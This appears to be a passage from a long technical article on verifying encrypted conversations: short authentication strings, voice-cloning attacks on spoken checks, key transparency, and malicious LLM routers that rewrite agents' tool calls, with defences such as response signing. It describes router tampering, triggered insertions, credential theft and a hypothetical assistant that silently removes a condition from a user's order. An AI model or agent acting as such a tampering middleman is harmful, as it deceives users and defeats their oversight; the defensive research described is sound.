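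Vaudenay recommended 50 bits for a network of about a million devices, each running the protocol about a thousand times. That length keeps the risk to any one user near 1 in 1,000, and five short English words can encode it. Keeping the risk that low for the whole network would take 68 bits. On a live call, Alice and Bob know they are comparing the strings of the current session, so mixing sessions in this way is much harder.

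### Why Signal's safety numbers are longer

The encrypted messenger Signal has users compare a 60-digit *safety number*, with 30 digits for each person. Each person's 30 digits are a fingerprint, a shortened hash of their long-term public key. The fingerprint doesn't depend on a fresh exchange between the phones, so Alice can print hers on a business card and Bob can check it a month later.

A fingerprint has to be long because an attacker who knows Alice's can generate keys on its own computers for as long as it likes, looking for one with the same fingerprint. Thirty digits allow 10³⁰ possibilities, or about 100 bits, which makes such a search impractical. The mailing-list discussion *Short Auth Strings* (2014) noted that an attacker can also search offline for a match to a shortened session identifier, but gets only one guess at an interactive string, however fast its processor.

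A safety number stays the same until someone's key changes, usually because they have a new phone or have reinstalled the app, whereas a short string is new in every exchange and both devices have to take part in making it. Olvid, another encrypted messenger, uses short strings to establish trust between contacts. *Security Analysis of Olvid's SAS-based Trust Establishment Protocol* (Abdalla, 2020) examined its method, which builds on a protocol by Sylvain Pasini and Vaudenay.

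*Security without Trusted Third Parties* (Gu, Jarecki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension to X3DH, the key exchange used by Signal and WhatsApp. It adds one round of messages and lets people compare a short string of, for example, 20 bits. Comparing the string correctly would protect the conversation even if an attacker controlled the server that hands out the keys.

X3DH is *deniable*, which means a record of the exchange does not prove to outsiders that Alice and Bob set up a connection. The proposed extension weakened this property because it used a form of signature that could serve as such proof. *X3DH with Deniable Authentication without Trusted Third Parties* (Jarecki, Nazarian and Rai, 2026) replaced that signature with a value that only the intended recipient can verify, which preserves almost all of the deniability.

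### When matching strings hid an attack

Vaudenay's bound applies to the protocol, but the software Alice and Bob use may not implement it correctly. Schürmann and colleagues tested six apps that used ZRTP for calls at the time, including Signal for Android and iPhone. The most serious flaw was in Linphone for Android, whose ZRTP library, bzrtp, never checked the revealed public value against the commitment. A middleman could therefore search for a value that made the two strings match, and two people who compared their strings correctly could still be wiretapped.

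The researchers built a working demonstration. For a string of *b* bits, the chance of finding a chosen string within *n* trials is 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)ⁿ. Half a million trials almost always find a chosen 16-bit string, and two million find a chosen 20-bit string about 85% of the time. Linphone's developers added the missing check in 2016, after the researchers reported the problem. Ubuntu's entry on the flaw, *CVE-2016-6271* (2017), lists bzrtp 1.0.4 as the first repaired version and rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

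The other flaws concerned what users saw:

- Four of the six apps continued the call without ZRTP encryption when the key agreement failed. Someone holding the phone to their ear would probably miss the small change on the screen. Schürmann and colleagues recommended ending the call instead.
- CSipSimple and Linphone gave no warning when a stored secret no longer matched, although the ZRTP standard requires one.
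- Jitsi displayed a false warning of an attack during some normal calls. The researchers supplied a repair.

Schürmann and colleagues also described an attack by a contact whom both people had verified. Suppose Alice and Bob have each called Eve and compared strings with her. Their phones now store secrets shared with Eve, which ZRTP files under her app's identifier rather than her call address. If Eve later places herself between Alice and Bob, each phone recognizes her identifier and treats the call as verified. Of the apps that stored secrets, only Acrobits Softphone let users label an identifier with a name, which could reveal the swap. They proposed that apps tie each identifier to a call address automatically.

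Matrix has repaired its emoji check twice. In the original version, the emoji depended on the shared secret but not directly on the public values that produced it. The security researcher David Wong noticed that an attacker who substituted their own values might, with luck, produce the same secret on both sides, and the emoji would then match. The repair, which *MSC2630* proposed in 2020, added both public values to the calculation. ZRTP already did this by hashing the messages of the exchange.

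The second flaw affected the step after the emoji matched. Matrix apps use the newly verified secret to authenticate each person's long-term keys, and then sign those keys as trusted. In *Practically-exploitable Cryptographic Vulnerabilities in Matrix*, Albrecht, Celi and colleagues found that the software behind Element, the best-known Matrix app, could confuse a device's identifier with a user's master key. The server assigns device identifiers, so a malicious server could exploit the confusion to make Alice's app sign a key that the server controlled. The server could then have become a middleman in Alice and Bob's later conversations, even though they had compared the emoji correctly.

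The developers released a fix on 28 September 2022 and knew of no one who had exploited the flaw. The project's announcement, *Upgrade now to address encryption vulns in Matrix SDKs and clients* (2022), attributed it to a bug in one older software library and noted that independently written apps had avoided it. Albrecht and colleagues agreed that the software was at fault, but added that the specification had allowed the mistake by not requiring apps to keep the two kinds of identifier separate. Some of the same researchers later formally analyzed the protocol's core in *Device-Oriented Group Messaging* and concluded that it achieves the basic forms of confidentiality and authentication.

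Verifying keys may also matter when encryption software has a flaw. According to CyberInsider's *Matrix disputes confidentiality break claims in crypto library* (2026), the security researcher Soatok reported in February 2026 that Matrix's newer encryption library failed to reject an all-zero Diffie-Hellman result, which is similar to the degenerate values that ZRTP phones refuse. Soatok argued that the flaw could expose whole conversations. Matrix's developers agreed that the check was missing but denied that this could happen, because Matrix authenticates the keys it distributes. Their argument is therefore strongest for people who have verified each other's keys.

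In Bluetooth pairing, a middleman could exploit confusion over what the user was meant to do with the string. Two pairing devices may display the same six-digit number for the user to compare, or one may display a number for the user to type into the other. *Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing* (von Tschirschnitz et al., 2021) showed that a middleman could make the two devices use different methods at the same time. The user would see a number on one device, type it into the other as asked, and unknowingly approve two separate connections to the middleman. Both methods worked as designed, but neither device confirmed which method the other was using. Clearer on-screen instructions reduce the risk, for example by telling the user never to type a comparison number into another device. Making both devices use the same method, or making the two kinds of number look different, is a more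 reliable fix.

### What a match proves

If the software is sound and the strings match, Alice's and Bob's devices almost certainly share a key, and nobody has swapped their public values. A model on the path is again an outsider without the key.

Comparing strings is only reliable if nobody can break Diffie-Hellman. A model that could compute the secret from the public values would not need to replace them, so the strings would match while it read and altered the conversation. Matrix's emoji check uses a 256-bit curve, and ZRTP can use one too, so the undisclosed cryptographic findings of December 2026 may matter here.

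A match also verifies only the two devices that took part. Albrecht and colleagues found that a malicious Matrix server could add a member to an encrypted group. Element displayed the new member and warned about unverified devices, but someone in the group had to notice and react. ZRTP allows a middleman that the user has approved beforehand, such as a company's telephone exchange. The exchange can decrypt a call and pass each person's string to the other, so the strings match even though the exchange can hear everything. A model running on the exchange could then alter the call.

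The string also doesn't show who or what is operating Bob's device. If someone has stolen Bob's unlocked phone, the strings will still match. Alice has to recognize Bob's voice, which a model may be able to imitate, and both of them have to notice a wrong word.

The string is even less useful for checking the text. If an assistant on Alice's phone removes the inspection condition from her order before the phone encrypts it, she and Bob can still read "spearhead Yucatan" to each other and find that their strings match.

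## When the model can also rewrite the comparison

On a call, Alice and Bob read "spearhead Yucatan" aloud over the same network that carries the rest of the conversation. The 2⁻ᵏ limit on a middleman's chances therefore holds only if nobody can replace the spoken string without Alice or Bob noticing. A middleman who could imitate both voices might let each of them hear the string they expected, even when the two strings differ. A longer string would then help very little, because even two PGP words match by luck far less often than listeners accept a cloned voice.

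### The ZRTP standard's reply, and the first test

Zimmermann and colleagues considered this objection in the ZRTP standard and suggested calling it the "Rich Little" attack, after a well-known impressionist. They accepted that software can change a voice, but argued that imitation is only part of the task, because the middleman doesn't know when the callers will read the string, which of them will read it, or what they will say around it. People can work PGP words into a conversation in unpredictable ways. On a video call, the lips must also match. To stay hidden, the middleman has to do all this without a single mistake.

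They also argued that the check works between strangers, who can't recognize each other's voices. Alice only has to notice if the voice that reads the string differs from the voice in the rest of the call.

*Wiretapping via Mimicry* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2014) tested how well people do this. Its 30 participants listened to three sentences from a speaker and then judged whether further recordings came from the same person. They accepted a different person's voice about 18% of the time. When software had converted another voice into the speaker's, using less than three minutes of the speaker's speech, they accepted it 51% of the time, close to the 55% for the speaker's real voice with different background noise. They most often accepted strings pieced together from the speaker's own earlier words, at 78%.

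Seeing the speaker's lips did little to help participants detect the forgery. Shirvanian and Saxena showed them a video in which the speaker's lips formed a different string from the one in the audio, and only two people noticed. But the study was small, it used only one or two samples of each kind of forgery, and English was not the first language of 72% of the participants.

Bonneau (2015), in *Pour one out for "voice authentication"*, concluded that voice authentication was broken and that new systems should not use it. People read out a code in a flat voice, which is easier to imitate. If only one person reads the code, the middleman may only need to forge the other's "yes". Bonneau conceded that the experiment was "a bit short of a working attack", because the participants had only just heard the voices and inserting forged speech into a live call would take considerable engineering.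 But callers would probably pay less attention than participants in a study. Bonneau did not want to keep the spoken check even as an extra layer, because it uses up the little attention people are willing to give to security. He also expected the problem to get worse, because speech synthesis and morphing would improve while human hearing would not.

### What has changed since

The standard's argument about timing weakened in 2024, when Lee's *Audio-jacking* described a demonstration at IBM. A program sat between two speakers on a live call while a language model processed what they said. When one speaker gave a bank account number, the other heard a false number in a clone of the speaker's voice. The rest of the conversation passed through unchanged. The model could infer from context that "Could you repeat it?" referred to the account. Cloning a voice required three seconds of recorded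 speech.

IBM's program was slow and covered its pauses with filler phrases. It altered an account number, not an authentication string, and the call was staged, so it doesn't show how many people would be fooled. Lee advised people to paraphrase and repeat sensitive details. This can expose a clumsy substitution, but the repetition passes through the same program, which could alter it too.

Voice conversion has since become faster. *MeanVC* (2025) converts speech into a voice it was not trained on, with a total delay of about 212 milliseconds on a single processor core. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports a delay of 20 milliseconds, excluding computing and network time. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes a "step change" in the ability of synthetic speech to deceive listeners, after decades of gradual improvement.

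Under the ZRTP standard, strangers must hear two voices in succession and decide whether they belong to one person. Two recent studies tested people on almost exactly this task. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2025) cloned 220 speakers with a commercial service and played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners. Tang and Groh (*VIPBench*, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. The table shows how often listeners judged that two recordings came from the same person.

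| Study | Same person, both real | Real voice and its imitation | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirvanian and Saxena, 30 listeners | 55% | 51% (converted), 78% (pieced together) | 18% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 304 listeners (medians) | 100% | 83% | 11% |
| Tang and Groh, 1,290 listeners | 69% | 59% | 26% |

The studies used different recordings, so percentages in different rows are hard to compare. But within each row, listeners treated an imitation much more like the real person than like a stranger. Tang and Groh's listeners rejected the real person in 31% of judgments. If Alice is that unsure of genuine voices, she may blame a bad connection when a voice sounds odd.

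Asking people to listen for a synthetic voice is not much better. In a second experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial, but they correctly identified only 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips and with spontaneous speech, whereas an authentication string is short and read aloud. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make them better at recognizing it.

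Bonneau's point about familiar voices is still partly open. About 78% of the judgments in VIPBench came from listeners who had not identified the speaker. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people found clones of themselves and their friends no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. This suggests that friends notice a difference, but the study collected impressions and did not test whether they could identify a clone. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) simulated scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends and found a cloned familiar voice from a trusted number highly persuasive.

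None of these experiments had friends compare a string during a live call. The spoken check still works against a middleman who can't imitate voices, and one who can still runs some risk of being discovered. But the evidence no longer supports treating a familiar voice as proof that Bob read the string.

### Many people never compare

Even a perfect ear doesn't help if nobody makes the comparison. In *When SIGNAL Hits the Fan* (2016), Svenja Schröder and colleagues simulated a man-in-the-middle attack on Signal users. Of their 28 participants, 21 failed to compare keys correctly with their partner. In *Is That You, Alice?* (2017), Elham Vaziripour and colleagues asked 36 pairs of people to make sure that they were talking to each other on WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. When the researchers explained only the threat, an average of 14% found and completed the app's key check. When they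 also explained why the check mattered, 79% did, so most people were able to do it.

People who do compare can also miss a difference. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (2016), Sergej Dechand and colleagues tested six ways of writing key fingerprints on 1,047 people. Participants missed about 10% of the false fingerprints written in hexadecimal, which mixes digits with the letters A to F, but only about 3% of those written as sentences. These false fingerprints resembled the real ones, whereas a middleman who fails against a short authentication string usually leaves Alice and Bob with two quite different strings, which are easier to tell apart.

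Comparing two texts over a distance is harder than comparing them side by side. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) reports that a 2017 study of remote fingerprint checks found poor usability and high error rates.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered inattentive users the main weakness of the method. They hoped that involving both callers would help, since either can notice a mismatch.

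### When software does the comparing

It seems natural to hand such a tedious task to software, and some people have to because they are blind and can't read the string on the screen, or deaf and can't hear Bob say it. Whether this is safe depends on where the software runs and what it receives.

Zimmermann and colleagues rule out a robot voice at the other end of the call, but they allow Alice's own phone to read its string to her in a robot voice, provided she can easily tell that the voice comes from her phone. The phone computed the string itself, so the middleman is not involved in this step. For voicemail and other automated systems, they recommend certificates or a secret stored during an earlier call between humans.

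Captions are more dangerous because they remove the voice. If a program on Alice's phone turns Bob's speech into text, a forged "spearhead Yucatan" looks the same as a real one, and Alice loses her only evidence of who spoke. If the captions come from a model in the network, the model she is checking could show her the string she expects without imitating anyone's voice. Live translation causes the same problem when the translator replaces Bob's voice with its own.

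Bob could instead type the string he hears into his phone and let the phone compare. This prevents careless comparisons, but Bob still has to tell Alice the result. Shirvanian and Saxena found that listeners were about as bad at recognizing a forged "yes" or "no" as a forged string.

A safer design lets the devices compare keys over a path that the middleman does not control. Google's *Android System Key Verifier* does this for encrypted messaging apps. It stores contacts' public keys in a system service on the phone, outside the app, and shows the same screens whichever app requests a check. If another company's app reports the wrong key, whether by accident or by design, this separate service can detect the mismatch. However, Google makes both Google Messages and the verifier, so Alice gets no independent check from another company when she uses that app.

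### Checks that do not depend on a voice

The simplest alternative is for Alice and Bob to meet, because no model on the network can change what Alice sees on Bob's screen. Many apps make the comparison easier with a *QR code*, a square pattern that contains the key information. One phone scans the other's code, and the software compares every digit. Google Messages offers this check on Android 10 or later, but not on tablets, wearables or phones with the reduced Android Go system.

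Scanning a QR code does not guarantee that people have met, because Google also lets users scan a screenshot of a contact's code. If Bob sends the screenshot through the channel that Alice wants to check, a middleman could replace it. Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* tells users to compare codes in person, by phone or over FaceTime, Apple's video calling service. Imitation is again a risk with the last two options, but a middleman on iMessage would also have to control the phone or FaceTime call, so using a second channel still makes the attack harder.

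A secret agreed beforehand can also help. The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw family codewords as the only immediate defense against cloned voices. A codeword can expose a scammer who calls Alice and pretends to be Bob, but not a middleman who connects her to the real Bob, because the middleman can pass on Bob's correct answer. To detect the middleman, Alice and Bob need to feed the secret into the key agreement instead of saying it aloud, as in *password-authenticated key exchange*. The two phones reach the same key only if both users entered the same secret, and a middleman gets one guess per attempt. The secret must be hard to guess, and Alice and Bob must have agreed on it somewhere safe.

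With ZRTP's key continuity, a comparison that Alice and Bob once made face to face also protects their later calls. Someone who steals the stored secret has to intercept the very next call, because any call they miss replaces the secret. But if Bob loses his stored secrets, he and Alice have to compare strings aloud again, and a middleman who can imitate his voice well could wait for that moment.

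### Key transparency: a public record of everyone's keys

Messaging companies have begun to offer a check that needs neither a voice nor a meeting and can expose a server that hands out false keys. *Key transparency* makes the company record every key in a log that only grows. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, explains how Signal's version works:

- Alice's app looks up Bob's key and checks that the log contains it.
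- Bob's app regularly looks up his own entry and can notice a key that he did not create.
- Outside auditors check that the company only adds to the log, and sign a single version of it. Without them, the company could show Alice a log with a false key and Bob a log with the real one.

The auditors can't tell whether a new key belongs to Bob. Only his app can, so all three checks are necessary. Alice's app also has to repeat its lookup, since an attacker could insert a false key and later restore the real one. The log is a *Merkle tree*, in which a single hash depends on every entry, so the auditors can approve the whole log by signing that hash. Finding an entry among a billion takes at most about 30 steps. Signal scrambles phone numbers and usernames before the auditors see them.

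Four large messaging services now use key transparency:

| Service | Available since | What the user has to do | Who checks the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2023 | Nothing, according to Meta | Cloudflare |
| iMessage | 2023 | Turn the feature on | The users' own devices; outsiders can audit part of the system |
| Messenger | November 2025 | Nothing for the automatic check, which covers one-on-one chats | Cloudflare |
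| Signal | August 2026 | Tap a button to check a contact; the app checks the user's own entry by itself | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

Meta's *WhatsApp key transparency* (2023) announced the first of these, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, became its outside auditor. According to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), Messenger publishes a new version of its log about every two minutes. Every device has its own key, so each version contains hundreds of thousands of new ones, and comparing them all by hand would be cumbersome. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a stricter design in which users' devices check the log's consistency themselves and can detect if the company shows people different versions. But Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification* notes that alerts appear in a group chat only if everyone in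 the group has turned the feature on.

Signal added its check because comparing safety numbers was too much work for people. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* says "almost nobody did that" but gives no figure. Yen says the new system offers the same assurance as a manual comparison, which is too generous when speed matters. Trail of Bits (2026), the security company that runs one of the auditors, calculates that a fully malicious server could show people different logs for up to a week before their apps displayed warnings. Bob could have paid the 4,900 euros by then, whereas a correct comparison of safety numbers would reveal the false key before Alice sent her order.

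The warning can also be hard to interpret. If the check fails, Signal says that automatic verification is "currently unavailable", but it shows the same message for harmless reasons, such as when Alice found Bob by username and doesn't have his phone number, or when he has changed his number. In such cases, Signal recommends comparing safety numbers instead, ideally in person. Users should also check their settings, because the two announcements give different impressions of the default: Trail of Bits explains how to turn the feature on, while Yen explains how to turn it off.

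Imitating Bob's voice doesn't defeat key transparency, but taking over his account does, because the log would then correctly record the intruder's key. Apple likewise warns that its feature is not designed to stop phishing or other text scams. Key transparency also works only when the two devices encrypt to each other's keys, and an ordinary phone call translated by a carrier's model has no such keys for Alice to look up.

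## Relays that are allowed to decrypt

A translator in a phone network has to decrypt what it translates, and many people now let a service between them and an AI model decrypt their messages too. Suppose Bob uses an AI agent to make payments. The agent is a program that reads Alice's order, sends it to a language model and carries out the action the model returns. It reaches the model through a *relay*, which vendors also call a router or gateway. Bob chose the relay because it is cheaper than the model's provider, or because one account covers many models. Once the inspection has passed, the model returns a *tool call*, a structured instruction to pay 4,000 euros, but the relay changes the amount to 4,900 before passing it to Bob's agent.

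No cipher failed. The provider encrypted the tool call with a key it shares with the relay, and the relay encrypted it again with a key it shares with Bob's agent:

provider → *K*₁ → relay → *K*₂ → Bob's agent

The tag on the second hop shows that nobody changed the message after it left the relay, but not whether the relay changed it first. TLS has no setting that lets a relay read a message but not alter it. Once the relay has the plaintext, it can encrypt any text for the next hop and compute a valid tag. A stricter check of the relay's identity wouldn't help, because Bob is connected to the service he chose.

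### Earlier relays: office proxies and email

Companies and antivirus programs have long decrypted web traffic to scan it for malware. They install their own root certificate on a computer, so its browser accepts their proxy in place of every website. In 2015, researchers found that Lenovo had sold laptops with Superfish, a program that used this method to insert advertisements into web pages. Every copy contained the same private key, so anyone who extracted it could impersonate websites to those laptops. The weakness of such *HTTPS interception* is that the browser can check only its connection to the proxy and has to trust the proxy for everything beyond that.

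Email has a better solution. A message may pass through several servers that can read it, so the sender's mail service signs the body and selected headers under a standard called DKIM. The service publishes the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names, where the recipient's server can find it. The servers in between can still read and route the message, but they can't change the signed parts without invalidating the signature.

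DKIM also has two weaknesses that matter for AI relays. A mailing list breaks the signature on a legitimate message when it adds a footer. A server can also remove the signature, which looks suspicious only if the recipient knows that the sender always signs.

### How many relays tamper

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers for language-model traffic. They bought access to 28 through online marketplaces and shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that the researchers ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back and watched the effects. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers and checked whether anyone used them.

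| What the researchers observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertions behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers therefore altered tool calls. Two of these had triggers. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only in certain sessions where the agent ran commands without asking. A short test would have missed both, so the true share may be higher. But the sample came from the cheap end of the market and left out routers that companies run for their own staff. It was also too small to show whether paid routers are safer. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, so their true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 18%.

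A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup questions and found no confirmed case of malicious insertion. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Even if 2% of all relays inserted code, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about two times in three. The study also included only English-language services that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and it sent single requests, which might not trigger an insertion designed to wait for a long session.

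Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round although the request had disabled them. None did so in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The relays might have added hidden instructions to the user's text or counted tokens differently, and the reported totals aren't enough to tell which.

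Bob may not know how many relays he uses. A reseller may buy from an aggregator, which may send requests to another router, which chooses the company that runs the model. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that the client usually configures only the first router and can't see the rest of the route. A single dishonest router can change a tool call, and the honest routers after it will pass on the altered version.

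Liu and colleagues tested this risk by setting up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people's routes soon began to use them, and 440 coding sessions passed through. In 401 of these, the agent ran commands without asking its user. The security company Dragos found a related confidentiality problem, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos sent about two million test prompts containing fake credentials to widely used AI services, and at least three providers showed signs of a leak. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, removed three providers after the report. It said nobody had breached its own systems, but its customers' prompts had still gone to companies the customers had not chosen.

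### What the developer sees

*Rewriting the Response Path* calls the missing protection the *response-path integrity gap*. A model's response consists of *x*, the prose a person reads, and *c*, the fields that trigger an action. The agent runs *c* without checking that the model produced it. This is reasonable on a direct connection, because the provider's encryption covers the whole path. With a relay in between, the encryption no longer does so, but the agent still runs *c* unchecked.

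In the experiments, the relay altered a field that triggered an action and kept the rest of the response plausible. The researchers used five models and two collections of programming tasks. Developers normally judge such work by running public tests, so the researchers added a security test hidden from the developer.

| Tasks | Condition | Passed the public tests | Failed the hidden security test |
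|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to Django, a web framework | Honest relay | 58.1% | 10.5% |
| Repairs to Django | Tampering relay | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Honest relay | 65.4% | 0% |
| APPS | Tampering relay | 62.4% | 99.7% of solutions that passed the public tests |

The public test results barely changed, the agent reported success, and the list of changes and the record of its actions looked normal. In a separate trial with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, one altered line reopened a known security hole in a web page. All unit tests passed with each of the five models, and the agent reported a verified fix.

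The Django result rests on only 12 software issues, each tried with five models. Its two percentages describe the same runs but count different things. Only 51.7% of the repairs passed the public tests, so at most that share can have both passed and hidden a flaw, which is less than the 69% might suggest. The APPS figure counts only solutions that passed. Across all APPS tasks, including those the agent failed to solve, the rate was 72.6%.

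Tampering also worked outside programming. On a benchmark of ten kinds of agent, it redirected 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. The researchers warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an injected instruction has to persuade the model, while a relay acts after the model has finished. For the same reason, training a model to resist manipulation can't prevent this kind of tampering.

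Software that inspects the response did little better. The most successful detector flagged text to which a language model assigns low probability. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 30% of the altered APPS responses and 9% of the Django ones. A classifier trained to recognize prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, and a set of fixed policy rules caught none. These tools look for suspicious content, but the altered fields were valid and plausible, as a payment order would be if its amount were changed from 4,000 euros to 4,900.

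In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious insertions. The four agents' own protections stopped none of them. Adding lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each response helped, but only partly.

Crosley reports a similar result from Liu and colleagues' tests. A filter that allowed only approved download sites and software packages blocked every ordinary attack in a synthetic benchmark, with a 1% false alarm rate, but it blocked no attacks from an attacker who knew how it worked. Such a filter is still worth having, because many attackers will not bother to adapt. Similarly, a rule requiring Bob to confirm any payment over 4,500 euros would stop this change, but not a change from 4,000 to 4,400 euros.

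### Signing the fields that trigger actions

The fix is for the provider to sign the tool call before the relay receives it. *Rewriting the Response Path* presents a system called sign-c, which follows the principle of DKIM. It adds a program in front of the model, the *gateway*, to sign the call, and another beside Bob's agent, the *shim*, to check the signature. Neither the model nor the agent has to change.

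The system has to sign the right amount of text. Relays legitimately reformat what they forward. For example, the provider might send

`{"name": "pay", "amount": 4000, "date": "3 March"}`

and the relay might pass on

`{"date":"3 March", "name":"pay", "amount":4000}`

Both versions give the same instruction, but their bytes differ in order and spacing. A signature over every byte would fail to verify on the second version, and users whose legitimate messages kept failing would soon turn the check off. But if the signature didn't cover the amount, the relay could change the amount without invalidating the signature.

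The gateway therefore converts the response to a *canonical form*, written κ(*c*), which is the same for both versions. It contains each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, the order of the calls, and the *finish reason*, a field that tells the agent why the model stopped. Changing 4,000 to 4,900 changes the canonical form, but moving the date to the front does not. The gateway then signs

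*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where H is a hash function. The other parts each prevent a different kind of substitution:

- *s* identifies the session, so the relay can't reuse a response from another conversation.
- *t* numbers the turn, so it can't repeat last month's payment.
- *q* is the request, so it can't attach a genuine answer to a different question.

The shim recomputes *b* from the request it sent and the response it received, and checks the signature with the provider's public key. It passes the tool call to the agent only if everything matches. The shim also signs Bob's requests in the same way, and the gateway rejects any that the relay has altered. An optional layer encrypts the body of each message between shim and gateway so that the relay can't read Bob's text. It leaves readable only the fields the relay needs for routing, such as the model's name.

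A relay could still delete the signature and claim that the provider never signs. *Key pinning* prevents this. Before any traffic arrives, the shim stores the provider's public key and a rule that responses on this route must carry a signature. It then rejects any response whose signature is missing or bad. If the relay sends the request to a different provider or model, the key doesn't match. The relay can still refuse to forward anything, but Bob will notice that.

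The key and the rule must reach Bob by a path the relay does not control. The shim can fetch them directly from the provider's website, or the software can have them built in, as browsers do with a list of sites that require encryption. If Bob gets the software from the relay's operator, the pinned key proves nothing, because the operator could have supplied its own key.

The researchers ran sign-c on new-api, a popular open-source relay. It rejected every tampered response. The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with about 17.8 seconds for the model to answer:

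2.97 / 17,796 ≈ 0.000167 = 0.0167%

It also rejected none of 694 honest responses in one test. That result is compatible with a true false rejection rate of up to about 0.4%, which a busy agent would notice. The relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. The researchers did not test responses that a relay reassembles from a stream of small pieces or converts from one provider's format to another's, so some relays may still cause false rejections.

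Sign-c's larger limitation is that it leaves prose unsigned. It protects the tool call that pays Bob's bill, but a relay can still deceive Bob if he decides to pay after reading a sentence such as "The inspection passed." Signing the exact prose would protect it, but in the researchers' tests, exact signing also rejected every response that the relay had reformatted. Where people act on what they read, the best option may be to connect directly to the provider, use the encrypted layer, or choose a relay in sealed hardware that can prove which program it runs.

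Nor does a valid signature help if the model misread Alice's order or the provider itself changed the answer.

### Do providers sign their responses?

No major provider appears to offer such signatures for tool calls yet. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI signed none of its responses, and that Anthropic signed the model's extended thinking but not its text or tool calls. Liu and colleagues also found no major provider that signed tool calls, and Crosley repeated the finding in October 2026 after checking the full study. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, had no such mechanism either.

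AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that Anthropic's existing signature field lets the service confirm that Claude wrote a block of thinking when a client sends it back. The provider does this check, so Bob's agent can't use the field to detect a false tool call.

Smaller projects go further. EigenLabs signs every response of its EigenAI service. According to its *Verify Signature* page, the signature covers the model's name, the prompt and the output, prose included, and the client can check it. The open-source library *llm_sign* lets any provider with an ordinary website certificate sign responses in OpenAI's format. It can also accept unsigned responses from older services, so it protects against a relay that removes signatures only if the client requires one. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a common format in which a provider's signature identifies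 both the provider and the model. It is one person's draft, submitted in August 2026, and not yet a standard.

The cryptography is old and takes little computation, so the delay probably has other causes. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant objected that thousands of servers in many data centers would need access to the secret key. Another replied that a separate, better-guarded service could sign the responses. The first also doubted that signatures would earn OpenAI more money. meawoppl (2026) argues that a signed answer is worth more to users, who can pass it on and prove where it came from, but the provider is paid for it only once. This reasoning applies best to answers that people want to share. Bob's agent needs a new tool call for every payment, so signing its responses would not reduce the provider's sales.

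Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic's FlashProve prototype lets a client verify which model answered a prompt, at 70 to 95 times the usual cost. A signature can't prove this, since the provider could sign the output of a cheaper model. But to stop a relay from changing a payment, Bob only needs to know that the provider approved the tool call, and a signature is enough for that.

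### Receipts for permitted rewrites

Some relays have permission to change the text. A company's relay may remove customers' names from a response, and another relay may translate it. Either change would invalidate the provider's signature. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a protocol for such cases, also called AEX, that keeps a signed record of each change.

Suppose the model answers in English and a relay translates the answer into German for Bob. The provider signs a hash of the English answer together with a hash of the request. The translator signs a receipt linking the hash of the English answer to the hash of the German translation. The final signature covers the German text that Bob receives. His software follows the chain backwards and accepts the text only if every change has a receipt from a party he trusts, so a relay he doesn't trust can't alter the text without his software rejecting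 it.

Requests can have receipts too. Bob's software decides how much of the request the relay may change without one, and it can also fix the *absence* of a field. This stops a relay from quietly adding an instruction where the request had none. For answers that arrive in pieces, AEX links the pieces by a running hash:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ∥ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the hash of piece *i* together with its number, and ∥ joins two values. The chain starts from the hash of the request. If a relay removes, adds or reorders a piece, the final value changes. Once a trusted relay translates or repackages the answer, Bob can't check the pieces as they arrive and has to wait for the complete text.

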